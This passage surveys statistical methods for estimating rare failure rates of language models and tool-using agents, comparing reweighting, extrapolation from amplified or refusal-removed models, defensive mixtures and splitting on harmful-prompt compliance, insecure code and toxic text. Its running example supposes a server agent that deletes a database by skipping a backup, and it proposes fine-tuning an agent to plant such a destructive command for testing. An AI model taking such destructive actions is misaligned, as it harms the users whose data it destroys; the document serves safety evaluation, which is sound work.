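In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman and colleagues start from one text and change it repeatedly, without building a second model. Each change cuts the text at a random point, and the original model writes a new ending. A rule for accepting or rejecting changes favours texts with a higher score, and reweighting corrects for this bias. The sequence of texts is a *Markov chain*, in which each text depends only on the one before it.

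Angell and colleagues say that Dorman and colleagues' experiments mainly measure the readability of stories from a small model. Yang and colleagues add that the reference values come from direct sampling, which leaves the rarest scores unverified. To test Dorman and colleagues' method on rarer events, Yang and colleagues applied it to five of their own token events, using the token's average log-probability as the score. They allowed it 1.38 times the compute of one estimate by their own method, including training.

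| Token | Reference probability | Trained q, reweighted | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2×10⁻⁴ | 6.2×10⁻⁴ | 6.0×10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 7.5×10⁻⁶ | 7.4×10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8×10⁻⁶ | 2.4×10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2×10⁻⁷ | 9.4×10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4×10⁻⁸ | 1.3×10⁻⁸ | 0 |

For the three rarest tokens, the chains never produced the event. Yang and colleagues point out that chains can still pass a standard convergence check in such cases. The check compares several chains with one another, and chains that have all missed the same region can agree perfectly. The comparison with the competing method is not conclusive, because Yang and colleagues ran that method with a fixed schedule that they did not tune for each event.

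### Extrapolating from models that fail often

Reweighting requires the target model's failures to appear in the sample. Extrapolation is meant to avoid this requirement by measuring how the failure rate changes between models. *Logit-path extrapolation* blends a model with a less safe variant by mixing the logarithms of their token probabilities in different proportions. An evaluator measures the failure rates of several blends that fail fairly often, fits a straight line to the logarithms of those rates, and extends the line to the original model.

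The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of that model with its tendency to refuse removed. They took harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 samples and those with none. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than reweighting did.

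This test provides little evidence about missing mass, because it measures only whether prompts in the first group get higher estimates than prompts in the second. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the result. The reweighting in the comparison was also weak, because it sampled from the fully unsafe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues first move that variant closer to the target.

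One objection to the method is that extrapolation can miss the same failures as reweighting. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the unsafe variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Extrapolating a line from the blends that often insult users would give an insult rate of 10⁻⁶, because those insults are almost all "numbskull". The true rate is 1.1×10⁻⁵. In the server example, using a reckless model that takes only route A would likewise give an estimate of 4×10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴.

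Reichherzer and colleagues developed a version that needs only one set of judged runs. Their amplified models reverse the effect of fine-tuning to a degree set by a number α. The fine-tuned model has α = −1, the base model has α = 0, and models with positive α fail more often.

The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts. The slope of its logarithm therefore equals the average slope of log p_α(y) over failing texts y, weighted by how often the amplified model produces each one. An evaluator can compute this slope for every sampled failure from token probabilities that are already available. If d is the difference between a token's log-probabilities under the base and fine-tuned models, each token of the text contributes its own d minus the average d over all tokens the amplified model could have chosen at that point. Averaging the totals over the sampled failures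 gives the estimated slope ŝ. *Score extrapolation* then estimates the rate at a target setting β from the amplified setting α* as

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In the running example about comparing secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 2, extrapolating back to the base model would divide the rate by e⁹, or about 8,100, and give 1.5×10⁻⁵. This estimate is exact only if the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α between the base model and α*.

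Reichherzer and colleagues choose α* by looking for the strongest amplification at which the line still seems straight. To find it, they measure how far the amplified models diverge from the base model at many settings, which requires sampled texts but no judgement about which ones failed. With the same number of judged runs, estimates from a single setting were typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four settings.

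### Reweighting against extrapolation on code

Reichherzer and colleagues compared score extrapolation with reweighting on 41 failure rates of models based on Qwen3-8B. Of these, 29 are for short expressions that can be written in either a secure or an insecure way. The other 12 are for whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests on code to find security faults. The reference value for each rate comes from directly counting at least five failures in up to 200,000 runs.

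They reweighted two samples. One was the same batch of 1,024 amplified runs they used for extrapolation. The other came from an amplification strength they chose with Angell and colleagues' criterion, using extra judged runs. In the table, an error of 2 means an estimate is twice or half the direct count. The spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count typically varies.

| Method | Median error, expressions | Spread, expressions | Median error, functions | Spread, functions | Judged runs |
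|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting the same batch | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting a tuned batch | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Reweighting a tuned batch was the most accurate method on expressions, but it needed about four times as many judged runs. On functions, reweighting the shared batch had the smallest median error but the largest spread. Most of its estimates were good, but a few were wrong by a large factor.

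The large errors occurred where the amplified models did not write the target's failing programs. Reichherzer and colleagues measured this with coverage, the share of directly sampled failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. Zero coverage means that none of these programs appeared in the amplified sample, though they may still have been possible under q. The estimates below are divided by the direct count, so 1 is correct.

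| Task and model | Direct rate (failures) | Share of programs found | Score extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting a tuned batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 1.2×10⁻⁴ (21) | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ (5) | 0.00 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8.0×10⁻⁵ (8) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 3.9×10⁻³ (20) | 0.90 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
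| Text patterns, later checkpoint | 1.9×10⁻⁴ (29) | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, 309 of the 1,024 amplified runs failed, so the evaluator had plenty of failures to reweight. The reweighted estimate was still only 0.013 times the direct count, or about 1.6×10⁻⁶ instead of 1.2×10⁻⁴. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.0082 to 0.02, and even the upper end is 50 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues computed the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the logged runs and repeating the calculation. These samples cannot include a program missing from the log, so the interval cannot reflect it.

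The tuned batch gave nearly the same wrong estimate, 0.016. Two reweighted estimates can agree because their sampling distributions give too little probability to the same failures, and here both distributions came from the same kind of amplification.

The file conversion task shows how a target's failures can differ from the amplified ones. The model has to read a file in a format called YAML without running any code hidden inside it. Fine-tuning taught it to use a safe loading function, so reversing the fine-tuning makes the unsafe function more likely. But all 13 failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe function. They failed the test because the program did not handle the error that a malicious file causes. Making the unsafe function more common does little to produce such failures. (Reichherzer and colleagues note that these programs fail the benchmark without showing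 the security fault it is meant to detect.)

At step 9, both reweighted estimates were about 20 times too low. At step 8, reweighting the shared batch gave 11 times the direct count, with an interval from 0.19 to 52. Reichherzer and colleagues explain that an estimate can be far too high when a rare failure happens to appear once and carries most of the weight. The server example with a thinly covered route has the same pattern.

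Score extrapolation was closest to the direct count for the five targets with the lowest shares of programs found. It does not require the target's own programs, but it assumes that the logarithm of the total failure rate keeps following the line. That assumption failed at step 9, where the estimate was only 0.12 times the count. The objection about two insults also applies here, because the slope comes only from failures that the amplified model writes.

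For each of the seven targets with shares of 0.90 or more, a reweighted estimate was the closest. Extrapolation was usually too high, by a factor of five for the earlier encryption checkpoint. It performed worst on a task where 698 of 1,024 amplified runs failed. There it would have overestimated two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71, while reweighting came within 6% of both. Reichherzer and colleagues exclude this task from the 41 targets because their method gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified runs fail. They added that rule after seeing the task's direct counts.

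Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. An estimate that had lost 60% of the failures would pass this test, since 0.4 is more than a third, and would also pass Yang and colleagues' test, which allows a factor of ten. The direct counts are also imprecise for the rarest targets, since a count of five failures is compatible with a true rate between about a third of the measured rate and 2.3 times it. The experiment would therefore certainly reveal a 50-fold shortfall, but it might not reveal the loss of a route that accounts for 60% of the failures.

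### Too much amplification

In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues tested amplification beyond the chosen setting. They repeated the reweighting for 35 targets at a range of strengths, with 1,024 runs each. All 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts both at the chosen setting and with α higher by 2. With α higher by 3, the median error was still only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low.

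For that target, a single token sequence had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at the previous setting, but it did not appear in the sample from the stronger amplification. Failures remained frequent and the estimates for most other targets remained good, so an evaluator who looked only at the median error or the number of failures in the log would have had no warning. Still stronger amplification produced more severe errors. The experiment used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how often such a miss would occur if the experiment were repeated.

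Extrapolation was more sensitive than reweighting to the choice of setting. With α higher by 1, only 6 of the 35 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three. As the amplified model's failure rate approaches 100%, it can hardly rise any further, so the line flattens. Extending that shallower slope back to the target gives too high a rate. Reweighting doesn't depend on a straight line, and it still worked after moderate changes in strength.

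### From short texts to agents

The texts in these experiments are much shorter than most agent runs. Yang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues limited expressions to 48 tokens, and the functions in their comparison had median lengths between 17 and 56 tokens. Angell and colleagues judged complete answers, but only answers to single requests from models that do not write out their reasoning first.

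Some results for short texts are encouraging. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues' method needed about 350 samples for texts of 10 tokens, 255 for 30 and 1,100 for 50, so the number of samples did not grow steadily with length. But these events depend on a single token, and the gains were smaller when three words had to appear. An agent failure may involve more steps. To delete a database, for example, an agent may have to find the right server, obtain permission and issue a command, with many possible actions in between.

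*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of a safety violation per turn of conversation across a population of users, a small fraction of whom are hostile, which is closer to actual use. It builds the estimate through a series of intermediate stages instead of reweighting runs from another model. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have tested reweighted estimates of rare failures on agents that use tools over many steps.

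Related work on agents suggests that such a test would be demanding. *The Replay Gap* (2026) studies switching models partway through a task. After an early switch to a stronger model, the new run departed from the logged one almost immediately. The paper argues that multiplying the ratios over 50 steps would leave very few logged runs with any influence on the estimate. It also says the coverage assumption is violated, because the logging model gives vanishingly small probability to most of the new model's actions. Unless decoding removes tokens, however, those probabilities are still positive, so this is under-coverage rather than a violation.

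Existing logs may be impossible to reweight. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* treats the distribution that produced the logs as unknown, because runs may come from different models, prompts and versions of an agent. The importance ratios can't be computed without the probabilities under q.

A new test could record those probabilities, but it would also need a reference value for the failure rate. If the rate is 10⁻⁴, counting a dozen failures directly takes about 120,000 complete agent runs. Yang and colleagues used a shortcut, adding up the probabilities of the final token, but this works only if the evaluator can tell in advance which next token would complete the failure.

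## Checks for missing mass and estimators that reduce it

Evaluators of real agents seldom have a reference value precise enough to reveal missing failures, so they need other checks. The simplest is to average the weights of all logged runs, including harmless ones, and see how far the result is from one, which is the expected weight if q covers everything p can do.

### Averaging the weights

If a share δ of the mass is missing and a single weight has standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall reaches two standard errors after N = 4σ²/δ² runs. For the reckless server agent that starts rebuilds but always makes a backup, δ is 6×10⁻⁵ and σ is about 0.5, which gives the 280 million runs mentioned earlier. Only half of all samples of that size would fall at least two standard errors short.

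Direct sampling reveals the same gap with far fewer runs, because 50,000 runs of the original agent have a 95% chance of including a route B deletion. The difference grows for rarer routes, since the number of runs needed rises with 1/δ² for averaging and with 1/δ for direct sampling.

Averaging the weights is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort and catches large errors. Correct weights cannot have an expected value above one, so an average well above one usually means the evaluator has computed the probabilities wrongly or lost some runs. In the earlier example of truncated samples scored with untruncated probabilities, the weights would average about 62. Averaging also reveals large losses of probability mass, such as the 2% lost when the reckless agent never starts a rebuild.

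A low average weight is harder to interpret. It may mean that q never produces some runs, or only that the heaviest runs are missing from this sample. Missing some runs may also be harmless, as with the ideal q, which produces only failures. The evaluator has to average the weights before self-normalising them.

### Effective sample size and the shape of the tail

The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the weights are spread:

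$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all weights are equal, and is close to one if a single run dominates. For a failure estimate, the version computed only over failures is more relevant. Yang and colleagues use both versions to control the training of q. They monitor the effective sample size of the whole batch until a tenth of the samples contain the event, then that of only the samples with the event.

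In the earlier example where q takes route B once in a million runs, a typical log of 1,000 runs contains about 200 failures. These all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is also about 200, the highest possible value. The effective sample size of the whole log is about 800 out of 1,000, which also looks healthy. With unlimited data, however, the ratio of effective sample size to failures would be about 1/72,000. A typical log would give the same effective sample sizes if q never took route B.

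A second diagnostic looks at the largest weights. For weights above a high threshold u, it fits a *generalised Pareto distribution*,

$$\Pr(w>u+y\mid w>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{k\,y}{s}\Big)^{-1/k},$$

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The larger k is, the more slowly the tail falls off. The variance is infinite for k of ½ or more, and the mean is infinite for k of 1 or more. A common rule is to distrust an estimate if the fitted k exceeds 0.7.

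The diagnostic works well when the sampled weights already show the problem. In the earlier example of 500 hit-or-miss steps, the largest 95 of 1,000 weights would give a k of about 2, which is a clear warning. But the 200 failures in the server log have identical weights, so there is no tail to fit. A route B failure, with a weight of 60, would create a tail, but the log doesn't contain one. The 283-fold underestimate in Reichherzer and colleagues' amplification experiment likewise arose because the text that mattered most was missing from the sample.

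An agent with a step cap has finitely many possible runs, so if coverage holds, its weights have a maximum and all their moments are finite. The fitted k therefore describes only the range of weights in the sample, not the true tail.

### Checks that bring in outside information

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, including those it does not sample. At each step of a logged run, an evaluator can therefore add up the probability that p gives to tokens q can never produce. This sum is uₜ in the loss formula. Averaging ΣLₜ₋₁uₜ over logged runs gives an unbiased estimate of the mass lost after the prompt.

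This is far more efficient than averaging the weights. Suppose the reckless agent starts a rebuild in 40% of runs but always makes a backup, and each decision is a single token. A run that starts a rebuild has a weight of 0.05 at that point, and uₜ is 0.003 at the next step, so the run contributes 1.5×10⁻⁴. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the lost mass of 6×10⁻⁵ to within about 4%. The lost mass is an upper bound on the probability of the failures it contains, but this estimate doesn't show how much of it consists of failures.

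The same inspection can reveal thin coverage. If the agent skips the backup in 2.5 rebuilds out of a million, it takes route B once in a million runs. The ratio for skipping is then 0.003/(2.5×10⁻⁶) = 1,200, and the evaluator can see it at every rebuild without ever sampling that choice. A shortfall can also build up across tokens whose individual ratios are small. Twenty successive tokens with a ratio of 2 multiply the weight by about a million.

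Yang and colleagues already compare the full lists of next-token probabilities during training, but their penalty barely changes when a route is missing. An evaluator looking for gaps should instead compute uₜ and the largest ratios p/q.

A small direct sample from p helps even if it contains no failures, provided that the evaluator also computes each run's probability under q. A harmless run with zero probability under q, or an enormous weight, reveals the missing mass. If the reckless agent never starts a rebuild, 150 runs of the original agent have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If the reckless agent's runs lack only the skipped backup, the evaluator again needs about 50,000 runs of the original agent.

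A second proposal is useful if it fails differently from the first. Suppose one altered agent overuses old scripts and another rebuilds databases carelessly. When the second agent first fails by route B, that failure has either a weight of 60 or a probability of zero under the first agent. Angell and colleagues do something related when they choose their steering settings. They draw each trial answer from a randomly chosen setting and weight it by its probability under the whole mixture of settings.

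Agreement between two proposals is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both proposals may come from the same source. Uesato and colleagues used earlier, less reliable versions of their agents to learn which starting conditions were dangerous. For the simulated humanoid, this reduced the typical number of episodes needed to find a fall from about 110,000 to 33. But they note that the approach is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways unlike the earlier failures.

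Evaluators can also plant a failure whose probability they know. They could fine-tune the server agent to issue a certain destructive command with probability 0.001 whenever it meets a particular file, and include that file in 1% of tasks, so that the planted failure has probability 10⁻⁵. Someone who doesn't know about it then builds q in the usual way, and the reweighted estimate for that command should be near 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues' token events serve the same purpose. A failed test shows that the method misses failures of this kind, but a successful one is only weak evidence that it catches failures that are harder to reach.

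Scoring such tests takes care because an underestimate may be more dangerous than an overestimate and some estimates are exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of loss functions with an adjustable balance between the two errors. One of them gives an estimate of m times the true value a loss of log m + 1/m − 1, so an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. A small correction keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. In the paper's experiments, a method with little bias scored best when both errors counted about equally, but one that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates counted for much more.

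### Mixing in the original agent

None of these checks puts a missing route into the sample on a regular basis. A *defensive mixture* does. Before each run, the evaluator uses the original agent with probability α and the altered agent otherwise, then keeps the same agent for the whole run. Every run gets a weight based on the mixture, whichever agent produced it:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{\alpha\,p(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,q(\tau)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

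The mixture covers every run that p can produce, so no mass is lost. It also limits the variance, because the average of w², with non-failing runs counted as zero, is at most μ/α. For rare failures, the mixture therefore needs at most about 1/α times as many runs as direct counting for the same precision.

In the server example, this protection adds few runs when q is good. The table compares a q that takes route A in 8% of runs and route B in 12% with a q that takes route A in 20% and never takes route B. The run counts are for a standard error of 10%.

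| Share α from the original agent | Largest possible weight | Runs if q covers both routes | Runs if q never takes route B | Limit on unseen failures after 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set by q alone | 400 | No number is enough | None |
| 0.1 | 10 | 460 | 6 million | 3×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 610 | 2 million | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 900 | 1.2 million | 6×10⁻⁵ |

The last column applies the 3/N rule for events that never occur in N runs. If a kind of failure has probability g under p, each run from the mixture produces it with probability at least αg, for any q. If it never appears in N runs, the evaluator can rule out values of g above about 3/(αN) with 95% confidence.

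The limit requires a category chosen independently of the runs that test it. One way is to list the kinds of failure that the altered agent produced and then check whether the original agent's runs contain any other kind. If they contain none, the limit applies to all unlisted failures together, with N times α replaced by the number of runs the original agent actually made. Limiting unknown failures this way requires as many runs of the original agent as direct counting would if it observed no failures. The altered agent's runs don't tighten this limit, because nobody knows whether they could contain the unknown failure.

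Mixing the two models' probabilities at every token, as in one of Angell and colleagues' settings, allows much larger weights than choosing one model per answer. Each token's ratio is at most 1/α, but the weight of T tokens can be as large as α⁻ᵀ, which is about 10¹⁵ for α = 0.5 and 50 tokens. This mixing makes the divergence finite, as Angell and colleagues say, but it doesn't ensure that a sample of practical size contains the target model's failures.

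### The five-nines study

Kim and colleagues use a defensive mixture over whole prompts. They call the problem "five-nines", after a reliability of 99.999%. Each of their maths problems has about 100,000 versions, and a failure is a wrong majority vote among several answers to one version. To find error-prone versions, they start with all versions equally likely. They draw a sample, make the names and numbers that appeared in failures more common, and repeat this ten times. They mix in the original distribution only after the last round, with a share of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

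Reweighting reduced the number of prompts needed most for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a problem where 81% of the failures involved the number 35. With votes among 16 answers and a share of 0.1, it needed 156 times fewer prompts than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The reduction was 85-fold with a share of 0.3 and 83-fold with 0.5. With votes among only four answers, reweighting was hardly better than uniform sampling, because random errors on many different versions obscured the systematic ones. Nearly all the other reductions in the study were by factors between about 1 and 17.

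Kim and colleagues could check their intervals unusually well because they had stored many answers to every version of each problem. They resampled those answers a billion times to get a reference rate, and reported savings only for settings in which at least 98 of 100 repeated 99% intervals contained it. An evaluator without such a reference could not apply this filter and might choose a setting whose intervals are too narrow. Kim and colleagues also included prompts from the training rounds in the final estimate, and the mixture's limit on the weights does not apply to those prompts.

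For combinations of model and problem with no failures, the reported upper limit is 5.3×10⁻⁶, the exact 99% limit for a million uniform draws without a failure. The training procedure leaves q unchanged when it finds no failures, so q is still the uniform distribution for these combinations. If the draws had come from a specialised q with a tenth of the original distribution mixed in, the limit would have to be ten times higher.

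### Copying promising partial runs

Another group of methods always samples from p but spends more effort on some partial runs than on others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a method from molecular simulation. The method starts N texts with a weight of 1/N each and pauses them at fixed checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it sorts the partial texts into groups and allots about the same number of copies to each group. It draws a group's n copies from its members in proportion to their weights, then divides the group's total weight W equally among the copies. The original model then continues every copy independently. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that end in failure.

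The copying does not bias the estimate. A partial text with weight wᵢ gets n × wᵢ/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is still wᵢ. Since p generates every token, the expected estimate is the true failure rate no matter how the evaluator forms the groups.

Suppose 1,000 runs of the original server agent pause after the first decision, when about 20 have started a rebuild. An evaluator puts these in one group and the rest in another, then makes 500 copies from each group. Each rebuild copy has a weight of 0.02/500 = 4×10⁻⁵. On average, 1.5 of the 500 skip the backup, so they contribute 6×10⁻⁵ to the estimate, which is the correct probability of this failure. Ordinary sampling would produce only 0.06 such failures per 1,000 runs.

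But this grouping makes route A harder to find. The runs that opened the old script are in the other group, which has shrunk from 980 runs to 500. Route A failures therefore appear about half as often as under direct counting, and each has about twice the weight. The estimate is still right on average, but most samples contain only route B failures. Sampling from p rules out lost mass, but a route that the score ranks low can still be missing from a sample of practical size.

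The best score would be each partial run's chance of eventually failing. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has this score, because before the first token it equals the failure rate itself. Liu and colleagues show how a poor substitute increases the variance. A group with probability m under p and a share s of the copies contributes m²(U + V)/s to the variance at each intermediate checkpoint. U measures how much the chance of failure will vary before the next checkpoint, and V measures how much it already differs between members of the group. A good score reduces V by grouping texts with similar chances of failing.

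Liu and colleagues tested this with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and occasionally produces a toxic one. Their best version groups texts by the model's internal activations early in a story, when a toxicity score barely distinguishes between texts of a few harmless words, and by the toxicity score later. The table compares it with two other grouping methods over repeated runs of 14,336 samples. The gain is the number of directly sampled texts that one sample replaces.

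| Grouping | Average estimate | Repetitions that gave zero | Effective sample size | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity score | 1.29×10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 752 | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86×10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 751 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14×10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 4,085 | 0.18 |

Random grouping had by far the highest effective sample size, although nine in ten of its estimates were zero. Two of the three versions were worse than direct counting. The average estimates cannot show which method is more accurate, because the reference rate of 1.24×10⁻⁵ comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million and has a 95% interval of 6.6×10⁻⁶ to 2.1×10⁻⁵.

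A different test shows an advantage of sampling from p. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4×10⁻⁵ to 2.9×10⁻⁴. Two methods with proposals built for the old threshold missed about 60% of the newly defined failures. The weighted ensembles gave estimates within 15% of the reference without any new samples. An evaluator who expects to revise the definition of failure therefore has a reason to avoid a highly specialised q.

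*Splitting* methods, also called subset simulation, divide a rare failure into levels. They might keep the tenth of samples closest to failure, copy and vary these, and repeat. Five levels that each keep a tenth of the samples reach a probability of 10⁻⁵. *SCARCE* estimates that this takes about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for direct counting to within 10%.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* is the broader family of methods that reweight and copy partial samples. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the desired full text to choose which partial texts to copy, so that it keeps beginnings that lead to that text.

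Splitting can work without access to a model's token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply it to prompts, keeping and varying those that draw the longest or most repetitive answers. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. Because their prompts come from an artificial distribution, they present the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in actual use.

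The guarantees for splitting are weaker when the levels or the samples are approximate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's activations but uses a fitted distribution in place of the true one, so its estimate is unbiased only as far as the fit is accurate. *SCARCE* uses a martingale argument to bound the chance that an estimate is far too high, but not the chance that it is too low. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability of the levels it has used.

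*SCARCE* also corrects for failures that its score misses, by dividing by the score's *recall*, the share of labelled failures that it detects. If the score detects only route A and all the labelled failures happen to be route A, the measured recall is 100% but the true recall is 40%. The corrected estimate is then 4×10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴.

### What to report with an estimate

A report of a failure rate should describe the agent and conditions the rate refers to, including the prompts, decoding settings, tools and step cap. It should state how the log records crashed and unfinished runs, and whether the probabilities come from the software that generated the runs. It should also give the raw average weight, the probability lost at each step, and the results of any direct sample or planted failure.

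The estimate should come with a breakdown by kind of failure, showing how many runs of each kind are in the log and how much of the total comes from the run with the largest weight. The standard error reflects only the failures in the log, so the report should add a separate upper limit for kinds that never appeared.

Suppose the evaluator uses 100,000 runs, 10,000 of them from the original agent, and q never takes route B. There is a 55% chance that the log contains no route B deletion. The estimate is then 4×10⁻⁵, less than half the true rate, even though its standard error is below 1%. The evaluator would do better to report that deletions through the old script have a probability of about 4×10⁻⁵, and that all other deletions together have a probability of at most 3×10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 runs of the original agent with none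 of these other deletions.
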